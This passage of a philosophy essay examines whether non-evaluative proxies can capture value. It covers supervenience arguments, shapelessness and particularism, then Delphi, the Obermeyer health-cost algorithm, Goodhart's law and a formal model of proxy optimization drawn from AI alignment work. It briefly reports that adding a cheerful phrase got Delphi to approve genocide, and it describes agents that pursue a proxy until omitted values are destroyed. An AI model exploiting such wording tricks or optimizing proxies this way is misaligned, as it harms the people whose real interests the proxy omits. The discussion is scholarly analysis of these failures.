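If supervenience holds only with normative necessity, the argument still gives a match, but only across worlds that share our basic ethical principles. Bader, in *The grounding argument against non-reductive moral realism*, compares this to fragility. A glass's internal structure makes it fragile given the laws of nature, but an exact duplicate under different laws might not break. This match can still serve as a proxy, but it does not show that goodness and D are the same property, because the same property would have to match in all metaphysically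 possible worlds. Bader nevertheless thinks that anyone who denies the identity should look for a different argument, since for all we know the basic principles hold in every metaphysically possible world.

### Infinite lists

The list in the toy case has three entries, but a list for real acts would be infinite. Jackson labels his descriptions D1, D2 and so on, and Brandom points out that this assumes they can be counted. If a particle can occupy any position on a continuous line, there are more possible worlds than whole numbers, so there are too many to label this way. Brandom also asks what a language with disjunctions of this length would look like. Logicians can partly answer him with formal languages that allow disjunctions and conjunctions of any infinite size. Leuenberger uses such a language, and the proof doesn't require anyone to be able to speak it.

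It is less clear that combining non-normative properties always produces another non-normative property. Kim thought scientists should be free to combine their basic predicates by the usual logical operations. A physicist who defines a new property from mass and charge is still doing physics. But Kim's derivation also needs negation, since a profile includes the properties a thing lacks. Bader thinks that assuming the negation of a non-normative property is always non-normative would beg the question against those who believe in irreducible normative properties.

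James van Cleve proved the result without that assumption. Roughly, he replaces each complete profile with a thing's "nature", which includes the base properties it has but leaves out the ones it lacks. This works if the natures of good things are enough to guarantee goodness. In the toy case, "causes no suffering" would have to count as a base property, because pleasure and met needs do not guarantee goodness without it. This requirement seems minor, because we can check whether an act causes no suffering without deciding whether it is good.

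Majors has a more basic objection. He grants for the sake of argument that D is a property and that each profile in it is natural, by which he means non-evaluative, but he thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that D itself is natural. He proposes that a property belongs to a given level, such as physics or psychology, only if we can pick it out using the resources of that level, as physicists can pick out electrons by their mass and charge. Nobody could construct D without knowing which profiles are good, so he concludes that D is not a natural property. In his view, adding a new word for D to the language of science would not help, because we could make any property count as natural in that way.

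This objection seems right about how we would find D but less convincing about what D is. Somebody had to decide which three rows of the table were good. Once the list exists, the clerk can apply it without making any evaluative judgement, or even knowing that it has anything to do with goodness. So D is non-normative in the sense used here, although the reason for choosing those rows is normative.

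Majors also has a version of his principle that is not about language. On this version, things that share a natural property must have something in common that is visible at the natural level, and he thinks good things have no such common feature. If he is right, D might be useless in science, but it could still contain exactly the right cases.

Some philosophers deny that disjunctive properties exist. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, considers the predicate "is green or square", which is true of a green circle and of a red square. He argues that sharing this predicate does not make the two alike in any respect, since one is simply green and the other simply square. He also thinks no disjunctive property is needed, because the circle's greenness already makes it true that the circle is green or square.

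How damaging this is depends on what properties are. Majors notes that on some theories every well-formed predicate has a corresponding property, although he thinks those theories are mistaken. If he and Stratton-Lake are right, no property D is coextensive with goodness. But we can still say, without mentioning such a property, that there is a collection of profiles such that, necessarily, an act is good if and only if it fits one of them. The clerk can still use the table even if "fits one of the top three rows" does not name a genuine property. Stratton-Lake's argument does, however, threaten the claim that goodness is nothing more than D.

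### From coextension to identity

To reach that claim, Jackson adds the principle that two predicates ascribe the same property if they apply to the same things in every possible case. Bart Streumer, who extends the argument from ethical properties to all normative ones, calls this principle (N).

The standard test case compares triangular figures, which have three angles, with trilateral figures, which have three sides. Any closed figure with straight sides that has one of these properties must also have the other. Critics of (N) say that these are still two properties, because sides are not angles. Majors makes the same point about equilateral and equiangular triangles. Jackson replies that they are one property, which we can think about in two ways.

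Suikkanen describes Elliott Sober's attempt to settle the matter with two machines. One detects closed figures with straight sides, and the other detects anything with three angles. A triangle sets off both. Sober argues that its being three-sided sets off one machine and its being three-angled sets off the other, so these are two properties with different causal powers. Suikkanen finds the example appealing but admits it remains controversial. A defender of (N) could reply that the machines respond to the triangle's straight edges and to its corners. Edges and corners are different, but it does not follow that having three of one is a different property from having three of the other.

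Jackson and Streumer also worry that without (N) there would be absurdly many properties, because we can invent endless predicates that apply to exactly the same things. Critics answer that they need to count only some coextensive properties as distinct. Jackson asks how they would decide which. Majors suggests that an ethical property is distinct if we cannot do without it in our explanations.

Suikkanen thinks that intuitions about triangles have led to a stalemate, and proposes to settle the question with Leibniz's law, which says that one thing cannot both have and lack a property. So goodness and D are different if one has a feature that the other lacks. According to non-naturalists, features such as the happiness an act brings make it right. But an act satisfies a long disjunction merely by satisfying one part of it, just as grass is "green or blue" because it is green. They also think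 that once we know the relevant facts about an act, we can learn by reflection alone that it is right, whereas finding out whether it has D would take a great deal of observation.

A defender of (N) can answer with a theory on which a property is just a function that assigns to each possible world the set of things that have it. Goodness and D would then be the same function, and so the same property. But any random choice of things from each world would also count as a property, which many philosophers find hard to accept. Suikkanen concludes that Jackson's argument gives non-naturalists no new reason to worry unless someone first defends a controversial theory of properties.

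Bader, who also thinks that normative properties are irreducible, warns that rejecting (N) is not enough. Suppose we distinguish properties by what grounds them, meaning the facts that make a thing have them. In the toy case, changing the drip is good because it meets a need without causing suffering, and it satisfies D because of those same facts. So even this finer way of telling properties apart might count goodness and D as one. To solve this, Bader proposes that the same facts ground goodness and D in irreducibly different ways. Stratton-Lake thinks that Jackson could deny that there is more than one kind of grounding.

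Campbell Brown tried to reach Jackson's conclusion without (N). As Wielenberg (2011) reports in *The Failure of Brown’s New Supervenience Argument*, Brown argues that, given global supervenience, ethical properties that were not descriptive would never help to distinguish one world from another. Brown calls such properties redundant and says we should not believe in them, because we should not posit more things than we need.

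Wielenberg replies that we may have other reasons to believe in a property. He considers a God who exists in every possible world and knows all truths. Such a God would believe exactly the true claims in every world. Being true and being believed by God would then each be redundant in Brown's sense, so at least one of them could not exist. That would refute traditional theism in a few lines, which Wielenberg thinks is much too quick. He replies similarly to Brown's weaker version, on which only simple properties must not be redundant, and both replies seem fair. Philosophers who believe in irreducible goodness don't usually do so because they need it to tell possible worlds apart. Some think we can just see that certain things are good.

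Stratton-Lake points out that even if (N) is true, Jackson's conclusion does not follow. If "is right" and D pick out one property, we still need to know what kind of property it is. We can learn that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name one planet without learning what the planet is made of. Stratton-Lake gives the example of Sidgwick's view that pleasure is desirable feeling, and that pleasures have nothing else in common. On that view, "is pleasant" and "is a desirable feeling" pick out a single evaluative property. Likewise, if right acts have nothing in common except that they are right, the property that "is right" and D both pick out would be rightness.

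This makes the answer depend partly on which moral theory is true. If right acts were exactly those that maximise happiness, they would have something descriptive in common. Streumer finds this kind of dependence implausible and builds a further argument on rejecting it. He argues that, given (N), a simple theory such as utilitarianism would make rightness a descriptive property. But whether rightness is descriptive should not depend on which moral theory is correct, so it must be descriptive whichever theory is correct. Stratton-Lake replies that the two questions are not independent. G. E. Moore argued that being right just is producing the best outcome. If he had been correct, any theory that allowed a right act to have a worse outcome would have been false.

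Streumer concludes that there are no normative properties, because they would have to be descriptive and also could not be. On his view, it is not true that rape is wrong. Stratton-Lake thinks that in that case we should give up (N), since we are much more certain that rape is wrong than we are of any principle about when two properties are the same. Jackson himself described the reason for identifying coextensive properties as "strong but not apodictic", meaning not conclusive.

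### Using a match without settling identity

A factory that makes triangular tiles can check them by counting either sides or corners. If the tiles are closed figures with straight sides, both methods reject the same tiles. The inspector doesn't need to know whether being triangular and being trilateral are one property or two. The factory can also use the number of sides as a goal, since a machine that always cuts three straight sides will always produce three corners.

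Likewise, the clerk with the completed table will sort acts into the same piles whether or not goodness is identical with D. If Bader is right, the clerk identifies good acts by a different property that always accompanies goodness, whereas if Jackson is right, that property is goodness itself under another description. In both cases the clerk will make mistakes if the table leaves out a feature that matters, such as the patient's refusal, or if nobody can tell which row an act belongs in.

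Identity would not help anyone complete the table either. Stratton-Lake contrasts Jackson's argument with the discovery that water is H₂O. Chemists examined water, found out what it was made of, and then knew that whatever is water is also H₂O. Kim and Jackson infer a match from supervenience without examining any good acts. Even if goodness is identical with D, we cannot tell from their argument whether D includes a painless transfusion that the patient has refused.

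Chang's alternative to Values Proxy is to build machines that process evaluative facts themselves. If Jackson were right that the normative property is identical to D, a machine that recorded whether each act had D would already be doing this. Otherwise, it would be using a perfect proxy. The identity would change how we describe the machine, but not what it records or how difficult it is to build.

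## Whether the cases that share a value form a learnable pattern

Kim's argument produces a correct list for every value, but it leaves open whether the entries on that list have anything else in common. A hiring committee with verdicts on a few hundred past recruits can use them to judge new applicants only if good candidates resemble one another in ways that the committee's records capture.

Philosophers discuss this in terms of shape. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) describes the shape of a concept as whatever unites all the things that fall under it. An evaluative concept is shapeless at the non-evaluative level if those things have no non-evaluative feature that unites them.

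### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell raised this possibility in 1981, in *Non-cognitivism and Rule-Following*. His targets were Hare and J. L. Mackie, who on his reading thought that the world contains no values and that people project values onto it. On such a view, someone who judges an act cruel detects a non-evaluative feature of the act and responds to it with an attitude. Roberts reconstructs McDowell's argument in roughly these steps:

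1. If the view is correct, every evaluative word has a matching non-evaluative feature, which belongs to everything the word applies to and to nothing else.
2. An outsider who did not share the evaluative outlook of the people using the word could then discover this feature by watching them, and go on to apply the word correctly to new cases.
3. It is not plausible that an outsider could do this.
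4. A ready explanation is that there is no such feature for the outsider to find.

Suppose an anthropologist who has never cared about anyone's feelings attends a hundred dinner parties and writes down which acts the other guests call tactful. Roberts points out that slipping out of a conversation unnoticed can be tactful, but so can staying in it and drawing attention to oneself. Interrupting someone may be impolite yet tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder. If the anthropologist described the acts only by who left, who stayed and who interrupted, they would have little idea what the guests would call tactful at the next party.

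In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen quotes similar examples for other words. Margaret Little observes that someone can be cruel by kicking a dog, making fun of a sensitive person or forgetting a party invitation, whereas a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing to share chocolate with a child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but it might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder.

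Supervenience does not help the anthropologist. It guarantees some non-evaluative difference between a tactful interruption and a tactless one, but it does not guarantee that tactful interruptions and tactful silences have anything non-evaluative in common. McDowell thinks we may need to understand the evaluative word itself to see why "just those things belong together".

### A missing pattern or a hidden one

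McDowell's conclusion can be read in two ways: cruel acts may have no non-evaluative feature in common, or they may have one that nobody can recognise without understanding cruelty. Roberts takes shapelessness to mean that there is no common feature, not merely that we lack a word for it. But McDowell also remarks that if someone coined a word for such a feature, people might be able to learn the new word only by first mastering the evaluative one. That remark fits the second reading at least as well as the first.

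Whether the pattern is hidden or missing matters to anyone looking for a proxy. If it is hidden, people who understand what makes a good colleague might find it, write it down and give it to a clerk who doesn't. If it is missing, they can give the clerk only the list D itself.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka propose an account of thick concepts that allows for a hidden pattern. On their account, as Roberts describes it, to call an act tactful is to say that it has some properties of a certain general kind, perhaps to do with concern for others' feelings, and that these properties make it good. There may be a finite set of such properties, but the meaning of "tactful" does not specify which they are. An outsider could in principle discover them, but is very unlikely to.

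The anthropologist's failure to find a pattern proves little, because she would fail whether the pattern didn't exist or was just too complicated for her to find. Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that the pattern is missing. He notes that the strongest conclusion anyone explicitly defends is Kirchin's, that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know, and replies that for all we know they might not be.

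Väyrynen also doubts that any of this is special to values. Philosophers have struggled to define "horse" or "red" without using those words, and nobody thinks either word is evaluative. "Painful" may also be impossible to define in independent terms. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons*, compare reasons to tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no concept of purpose, so a physicist using only the concepts of physics could not see why tin openers belong together.

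Children learn to recognise horses from a few examples, and software can pick horses out of photographs, both without a definition. So the fact that nobody can define "good colleague" in non-evaluative terms is weak evidence that nobody could learn to recognise one from examples. A defender of McDowell could reply that horses look alike, whereas kicking a dog looks nothing like forgetting an invitation. That is true, but the two acts might be alike in ways that an onlooker has to infer, such as what the victim felt and what the agent knew.

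### The argument from learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there has to be a pattern. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their reasoning, which has these premises:

- People encounter only finitely many examples of the things to which an evaluative word applies.
- After enough examples, they can apply the word correctly to new cases.
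- The best explanation of this ability is that the examples have something in common, which people have latched onto.
- Evaluative words apply to things because of how those things are in non-evaluative respects.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the things an evaluative word applies to have something non-evaluative in common, although it may be enormously complex.

The premises about finite experience and new cases are hard to deny. McDowell's followers accept that people are competent with evaluative words, since they argue that insiders use these words correctly where an outsider fails. The dispute is about what explains the insiders' success.

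Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games have no single thing in common, only overlapping similarities. Chess resembles draughts in one way, and draughts resembles some card games in another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games still share a disjunctive feature, because each has at least one of the features that make up the overlaps. On Tsu's charitable reading, this shared feature is more than a list of existing games, because a new game could have it too.

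Tsu defends shapelessness with several rival accounts of how people learn concepts. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins as birds. She explains this by proposing that people learn the features of typical birds, which atypical birds lack. Another account comes from John Horty's work on default reasoning. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Neither account requires the learner to rely on a feature that all birds share.

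Both are plausible accounts of learning, but they support shapelessness less than Tsu suggests. "Resembles a typical bird closely enough" is a pattern, even if no single feature is common to all the cases, and so is a default with a list of exceptions. If someone could describe typical cruelty and the relevant kind of resemblance in non-evaluative terms, an outsider could use that description as a proxy for cruelty. These accounts therefore count against a single common feature, but a proxy does not require one.

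Jay Garfield's objection is more awkward for Jackson, Pettit and Smith. If the pattern is simple enough for people with finite minds to learn, it is strange that nobody has stated it, and if it is enormously complex, we need an account of how people learn it. A possible answer is that people often learn things they cannot state. Most English speakers know that "a big red car" sounds right and "a red big car" does not, but few could give the rule. This makes it credible that people have learned a complicated pattern in cruel acts, but we still don't know what the pattern is.

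The last premise, that words apply because of how things are, comes from the way people argue. Someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide has to explain the difference, as does someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural but doesn't object to spectacles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think this would make no sense if right acts shared no non-evaluative pattern. They describe someone whose verdict on an act changes with each non-evaluative fact, who thinks it wrong on hearing that it broke a promise, right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result.

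But this shows only that particular verdicts respond to particular facts. Supervenience, which McDowell accepts, already implied something similar. Tsu gives the example of jade, a word that people apply consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and compositions. He thinks it would be trivial to say that they share the feature of being one or the other. That might be trivial as philosophy, but a customs officer could still identify jade very well by testing for both minerals. This approach becomes difficult when the list of alternatives has millions of entries instead of two.

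McDowell himself attributes competence with a word to a "form of life" shared by the people who use it, Wittgenstein's phrase for their common interests, feelings and sense of what resembles what. In Tsu's example, a Chinese person sees an elderly man dancing in colourful clothes in front of his aged parents and recognises an act of filial piety. A foreigner might see the dance several times and notice everything the performances have in common without understanding why it is an act of piety.

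This explains why the foreigner fails, but there may still be a pattern. The people who share the outlook also have finite brains and respond to the sights and sounds of the dance, so there must be some regularity in which scenes they would call pious, even if the simplest way to describe it is "the scenes to which these people respond in this way". McNaughton and Rawling quote Jackson as counting such similarities, which depend on a relation to the people who use the words, as descriptive, and under the definitions used here, he can. But, as with the sommeliers, the pattern is only in what people judge to be pious or cruel.

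### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons makes a pattern look harder to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, holism is the doctrine that a fact can count in favour of something in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. An act's illegality is often a reason not to do it, but if the law interferes with people's private lives, it may be a reason to do the act in protest. In *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Nate Jackson (2016) recounts Dancy's example of a borrowed book. Having borrowed the book is normally a reason to return it, but not if we learn that it is stolen.

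Dancy uses holism to support particularism. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* describes particularism as a family of views that oppose giving moral principles a fundamental or important role in morality. Particularists compare moral knowledge to knowing how to use the word "and". The word joins two statements in some sentences, but it has a different use in "two and two make four", and another when a parent finds a child downstairs at midnight and says "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker knows a range of uses without deriving them from a central one. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences that it can make.

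Roberts thinks that anyone who denies that thick concepts can be split into description and evaluation must also be a holist about them, and accept that the features that make one remark tactful may make another tactless. She infers that there are no true and useful general principles about what tactful acts are like. Väyrynen disagrees, because tactful acts could fall under several hedged principles, such as "other things equal, changing a painful subject is tactful", even if the features those principles mention have nothing in common.

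Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism leaves room for principles, because a principle can specify the conditions under which a feature counts as a reason. For example, the principle "That you borrowed something is a reason to return it, unless the lender stole it" is general, but it lets borrowing be a reason in some cases and not in others, as holists say it can be. Hooker similarly denies that particularism follows from Dancy's distinction between reasons and enablers, the background conditions that allow something to be a reason.

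This reply is correct as a point of logic, but a holist can answer that the list of conditions never ends. Even a lender who did not steal the book might be planning to burn it, or might have asked for it in a fit of madness. Richard Holton has defended roughly this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls principled particularism. It holds that a principle explains each moral truth, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If so, a committee that relied on a finite rulebook would eventually meet a case that the rulebook got wrong, though that might take a long time.

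According to the encyclopedia, both sides agree that D is not a moral principle because it contains too much irrelevant information, has too many disjuncts and explains nothing. A clerk would not need an explanation, but could not use a list that long unless someone found a shorter way to express it.

### Twenty features

Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features determine whether an act is good. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of these features, and acts with a given combination are either all good or all not good.

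If goodness is a weighted sum, each feature has a fixed weight, and an act is good when its total exceeds a threshold. The learner has to find twenty weights and the threshold. A few hundred varied examples would usually be enough to estimate these closely and classify most of the other million profiles correctly.

At the other extreme, the verdict on each profile might have nothing to do with the verdict on any other, so a learner could learn only about one profile from each example. Someone who had seen 10,000 different profiles would know the verdicts on less than one per cent of all profiles and would have to guess the rest. Nobody could learn such a patternless set of verdicts from experience, so it is almost certainly not what people learn when they learn to use "good". Jackson, Pettit and Smith must be right to that extent.

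Holism rules out a weighted sum, because in a weighted sum each feature always counts in the same direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates holism with a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. Suppose someone knows that a scarf is either red or blue, and knows whether she has taken the drug. She should believe the scarf is red if it looks red and she hasn't taken the drug, or if it looks blue and she has.

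No weighted sum can give her the right answer in all four cases. Let *r* be the weight of the scarf's looking red, *d* the weight of her having taken the drug, and *t* the threshold the sum must exceed for her to believe the scarf is red. If the scarf looks blue and she has not taken the drug, the sum is 0 and the scarf is blue, so *t* cannot be less than 0. The two cases in which it is red require *r* > *t* and *d* > *t*. But then *r* + *d* is also greater than *t*, so when the scarf looks red and she has taken the drug, she will believe it is red although it is blue.

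She can fix this by adding a single weight for the combination of the two features. For example, if *r* and *d* are both 2, *t* is 1 and the combination has a weight of −4, all four answers come out right. With twenty features, the number of weights depends on how many features can interact at once:

| Largest group of features that can interact | Weights to learn, besides the threshold |
|---|---|
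| 1 (a simple weighted sum) | 20 |
| 2 | 210 |
| 3 | 1,350 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |

If a feature's contribution depends on one or two others, as in the drug and stolen-book examples, holism makes the pattern more complicated but still quite learnable. The learner faces as many unknowns as there are profiles only if features interact in groups of every size. Dancy's examples show that some features interact in small groups. They give no reason to think that features interact in groups of every size, and people's ability to learn evaluative words suggests that they do not.

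McDowell could accept the arithmetic and object to the choice of features. Suppose an act is cruel when it causes harm gratuitously. Someone who can recognise gratuitous harm has a rule with two features, whereas someone restricted to non-evaluative features may need thousands of weights to reproduce that rule. Evaluative understanding would then compress the pattern. This seems a plausible version of the hidden pattern, and it would explain why insiders learn so much faster than the anthropologist. It leaves open whether she could catch up with enough examples.

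The count also applies only if someone has already chosen the twenty features. If the list leaves out a feature that matters, no number of examples will reveal a rule that is always right. The table of pleasure, need and suffering, for example, left out the patient's refusal.

### Machines that classify moral cases

A trained classifier is in some ways like the anthropologist, in that it receives examples with verdicts attached and has to produce verdicts on new ones. The best-known experiment is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They took a language model already trained on a large amount of text and trained it further on 1.7 million moral judgements people had made about short descriptions of everyday situations. Human raters then accepted about 92 per cent of its answers on new cases, compared with 52 per cent for GPT-3,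 a larger language model without this extra training.

Some of Delphi's outputs fit holism rather well. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, killing a bear to please your child as wrong, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. Saving a child rightly changed the verdict on killing the bear but not on exploding the bomb. A rule that always gave the same verdict on killing, or on saving children, would have got some of these cases wrong.

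But small changes in wording could also produce terrible answers. People who tried the public demonstration found that Delphi would approve of genocide if they added "if it makes everybody happy". Delphi had probably learned, in part, to associate cheerful phrases with approval. That association gives the right answer for most everyday descriptions, because people seldom use such phrases when describing atrocities.

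The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. Jiang and colleagues report that it generalises better than ordinary language models but has limited cultural awareness and is prone to pervasive biases. An accuracy of 92 per cent therefore measures agreement with the raters, and if they share a prejudice, a classifier that reproduces it will score higher.

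General-purpose language models have since become far more capable, but rewording a question has continued to affect their answers. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave several models realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with those of human participants. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was put, so their advice could reverse when the same choice was rephrased. People did not show this bias. The researchers also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the bias probably comes from that training. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

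A classifier that reverses its verdict when only the wording changes has not learned the pattern in the acts themselves, at least for that case. But this failure is not evidence that there is no pattern. Human participants ignored the rewording, so they were responding to something in the dilemmas that stayed the same.

Delphi's successes are also hard to interpret, because its training made it much less of an outsider than the anthropologist. The text it learned from was full of people praising, blaming and excusing one another, and the descriptions it classified often contained evaluative words. Someone who describes an act as "cheating on a test" or "bullying a classmate" has already largely judged it, so a classifier can get the answer right by learning that people disapprove of cheating and bullying.

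In one sense the classifier still uses only non-evaluative facts, since its input is strings of letters, and it has learned much of the regularity that connects those strings with the verdicts. But this is a regularity in how people describe acts, and the people who wrote the descriptions used their evaluative understanding to choose the words. McDowell could accept this result, because he said that an outsider might be able to learn a matching classification through the evaluative vocabulary, which Delphi had.

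A better test would give the classifier descriptions of everything the people involved did, knew, wanted and felt, without evaluative words, and replace the verdicts "cruel" and "not cruel" with arbitrary labels such as A and B. The researchers would also have to remove evaluative language from all the classifier's earlier training, which would be very difficult. If the classifier could then label new cases correctly, McDowell would be wrong that an outsider could not learn the word. If it failed, cruel acts might have no non-evaluative pattern, or the pattern might be too complicated for that classifier to learn from its examples.

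## How indicators of value fail

An indicator can hold across many examples and still mislead on new ones, as cheerful phrases misled Delphi about genocide. Indicators of value fail in two main ways. Sometimes people apply an indicator in circumstances where it no longer accompanies the value, although nobody has interfered with it. Other times people pursue the indicator itself, which breaks its connection with the value.

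### Health-care costs and health needs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used.

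The hospitals wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, so they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost therefore stood in for need, and need for benefit. Using cost made some sense, since sicker patients generally receive more care and cost more.

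Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with records of their health. Outside researchers seldom see all of this for a commercial algorithm. The team compared Black and white patients who had the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse laboratory results than white patients with the same score, including signs of more severe diabetes and anaemia, so the gap did not come merely from how the researchers counted conditions.

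The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients with the highest 5 per cent of scores, average costs the next year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All these patients had insurance, but poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination can keep insured people from getting treatment. Even a perfect prediction of cost would therefore have understated how ill the Black patients were. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs did not prevent this.

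To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, so the original scores had left out about three-fifths of the Black patients in the corrected group.

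The researchers also trained new algorithms on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the one trained to predict total costs, and 26.7 per cent under the one trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions. That is still well below the simulation's 46.5 per cent, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, whereas the new algorithm had to predict them from the previous year's claims.

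Changing the algorithm's target from costs to chronic conditions made it worse at finding expensive patients. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs when the algorithm predicted costs, but only 12.1 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. A hospital that cared only about finding expensive patients would have had a reason to keep the old target.

The hospital's doctors decided whether to enrol patients above the 55th percentile, so they could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

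The study covers one hospital, but the practice it examined was common. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

The case soon became a standard example of a bad proxy. In a commentary in *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) argued that most algorithms exploit crude correlations, which are often by-products of social relationships. They recommended causal models, which represent what influences what. Such a model could show that access to treatment affects a patient's costs separately from how ill the patient is. But many causal models can fit the same data, so researchers need experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

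The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. One severe illness can create more need than three mild ones, and patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The count was still a better guide to need than cost was, and the researchers established this largely with non-normative facts such as blood tests and diagnoses. They also needed the value judgement that the programme should help people because they were ill rather than because they were expensive.

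### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon built its recruitment algorithm to find the best candidates among thousands of applicants. According to Chang's draft, the algorithm selected applicants who matched successful past employees. Most past applicants and hires had been men, and the algorithm learned to favor men. It marked down CVs that mentioned things like captaining a women's chess club. Amazon later abandoned the tool.

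Resemblance to past employees may have been a reasonable sign of quality when the company compared men with each other, but it partly measured sex when the company compared men with women. Leaving sex out of the data would not have solved this, since the name of a chess club was enough to reveal it.

The episode is weaker evidence than the health-care study because it lacks an independent measure of how good the rejected applicants were. Chang takes both cases to show how hard it is to find criteria that cover a purpose and nothing else, and they support that. They give less support to her claim that the criteria fail because they are non-evaluative, because the researchers in the health-care study improved on one non-evaluative criterion by using another.

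### Goodhart's law

Nobody at the hospital was trying to make patients more expensive. If the hospital had rewarded doctors for having patients with high predicted costs, they could have raised those predictions by ordering unnecessary tests, and cost would have become an even worse guide to need. This would illustrate Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

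Economists study a similar difficulty called the principal–agent problem, in which one person designs incentives for another whose actions she can only partly observe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes specifying goals for AI systems as a closely related problem.

Goodhart's claim is false as a universal law. The parents' eight o'clock bedtime usually keeps working as a target, and the restaurant owner who aims at a longer queue may get one by cooking better. So the useful question is when pursuing a proxy makes things worse. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, Neth calls this outcome proxy failure and looks for the conditions that produce it.

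### Happiness without beauty

Neth starts from a mathematical model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, developed for AI systems. The model also fits a school that pursues test scores. It has four parts:

- **Features.** A state of the world is a list of numbers, each of which measures something relevant to value and has a lowest possible level.
- **True value and the proxy.** True value depends on all the features, and the proxy on only some of them. Each goes up whenever a feature it depends on goes up and the others stay the same.
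- **Limited resources.** Every feature uses up resources, so people cannot raise them all without end.
- **Pursuit.** An agent changes the world until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

Neth's example has two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Neither can fall below 0, true value is *x* + *y*, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Each further unit of a feature therefore uses twice as much of the resource as the last. The best possible state divides the resources equally, at about (3.32, 3.32), and has a true value of 6.64.

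Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the agent pursues happiness alone. The world starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6 and leaves some resources unused. The table shows an agent who gives up beauty only once the resources run out.

| Happiness (*x*) | Beauty (*y*) | True value (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy works well, because the agent can increase happiness by using spare resources. Once those run out, every gain in happiness requires giving up beauty, and the amount given up grows steadily. The last 0.05 of happiness reduces beauty by 0.70. The agent ends with more happiness than pursuing true value could have produced, but the world is worth 1.75 less than it was at the start.

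If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, it is worth 4, and the agent still finishes at (4.25, 0). Pursuing the proxy then gains only 0.25. The agent could have gained 2 by moving to (4, 2), which is worth 6, without giving up any beauty.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

The agent ends with no beauty at all. More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if pursuing a proxy leads the world to settle in some state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level in that state.

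The proof is that whenever an omitted feature is above its minimum, the agent can still raise the proxy. It can lower that feature slightly, which frees some resources and leaves the proxy unchanged, and then spend those resources on a feature that the proxy includes. The world settles only when the proxy is as high as the resources allow, so it can settle only in a state where every omitted feature is at its minimum.

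Neth's example is an academic department that tries to increase its number of publications. This may improve its research at first. But its members have limited time, and careful, original papers take longer to write than variations on an old one. If the department cares only about the count, it will eventually publish mostly variations.

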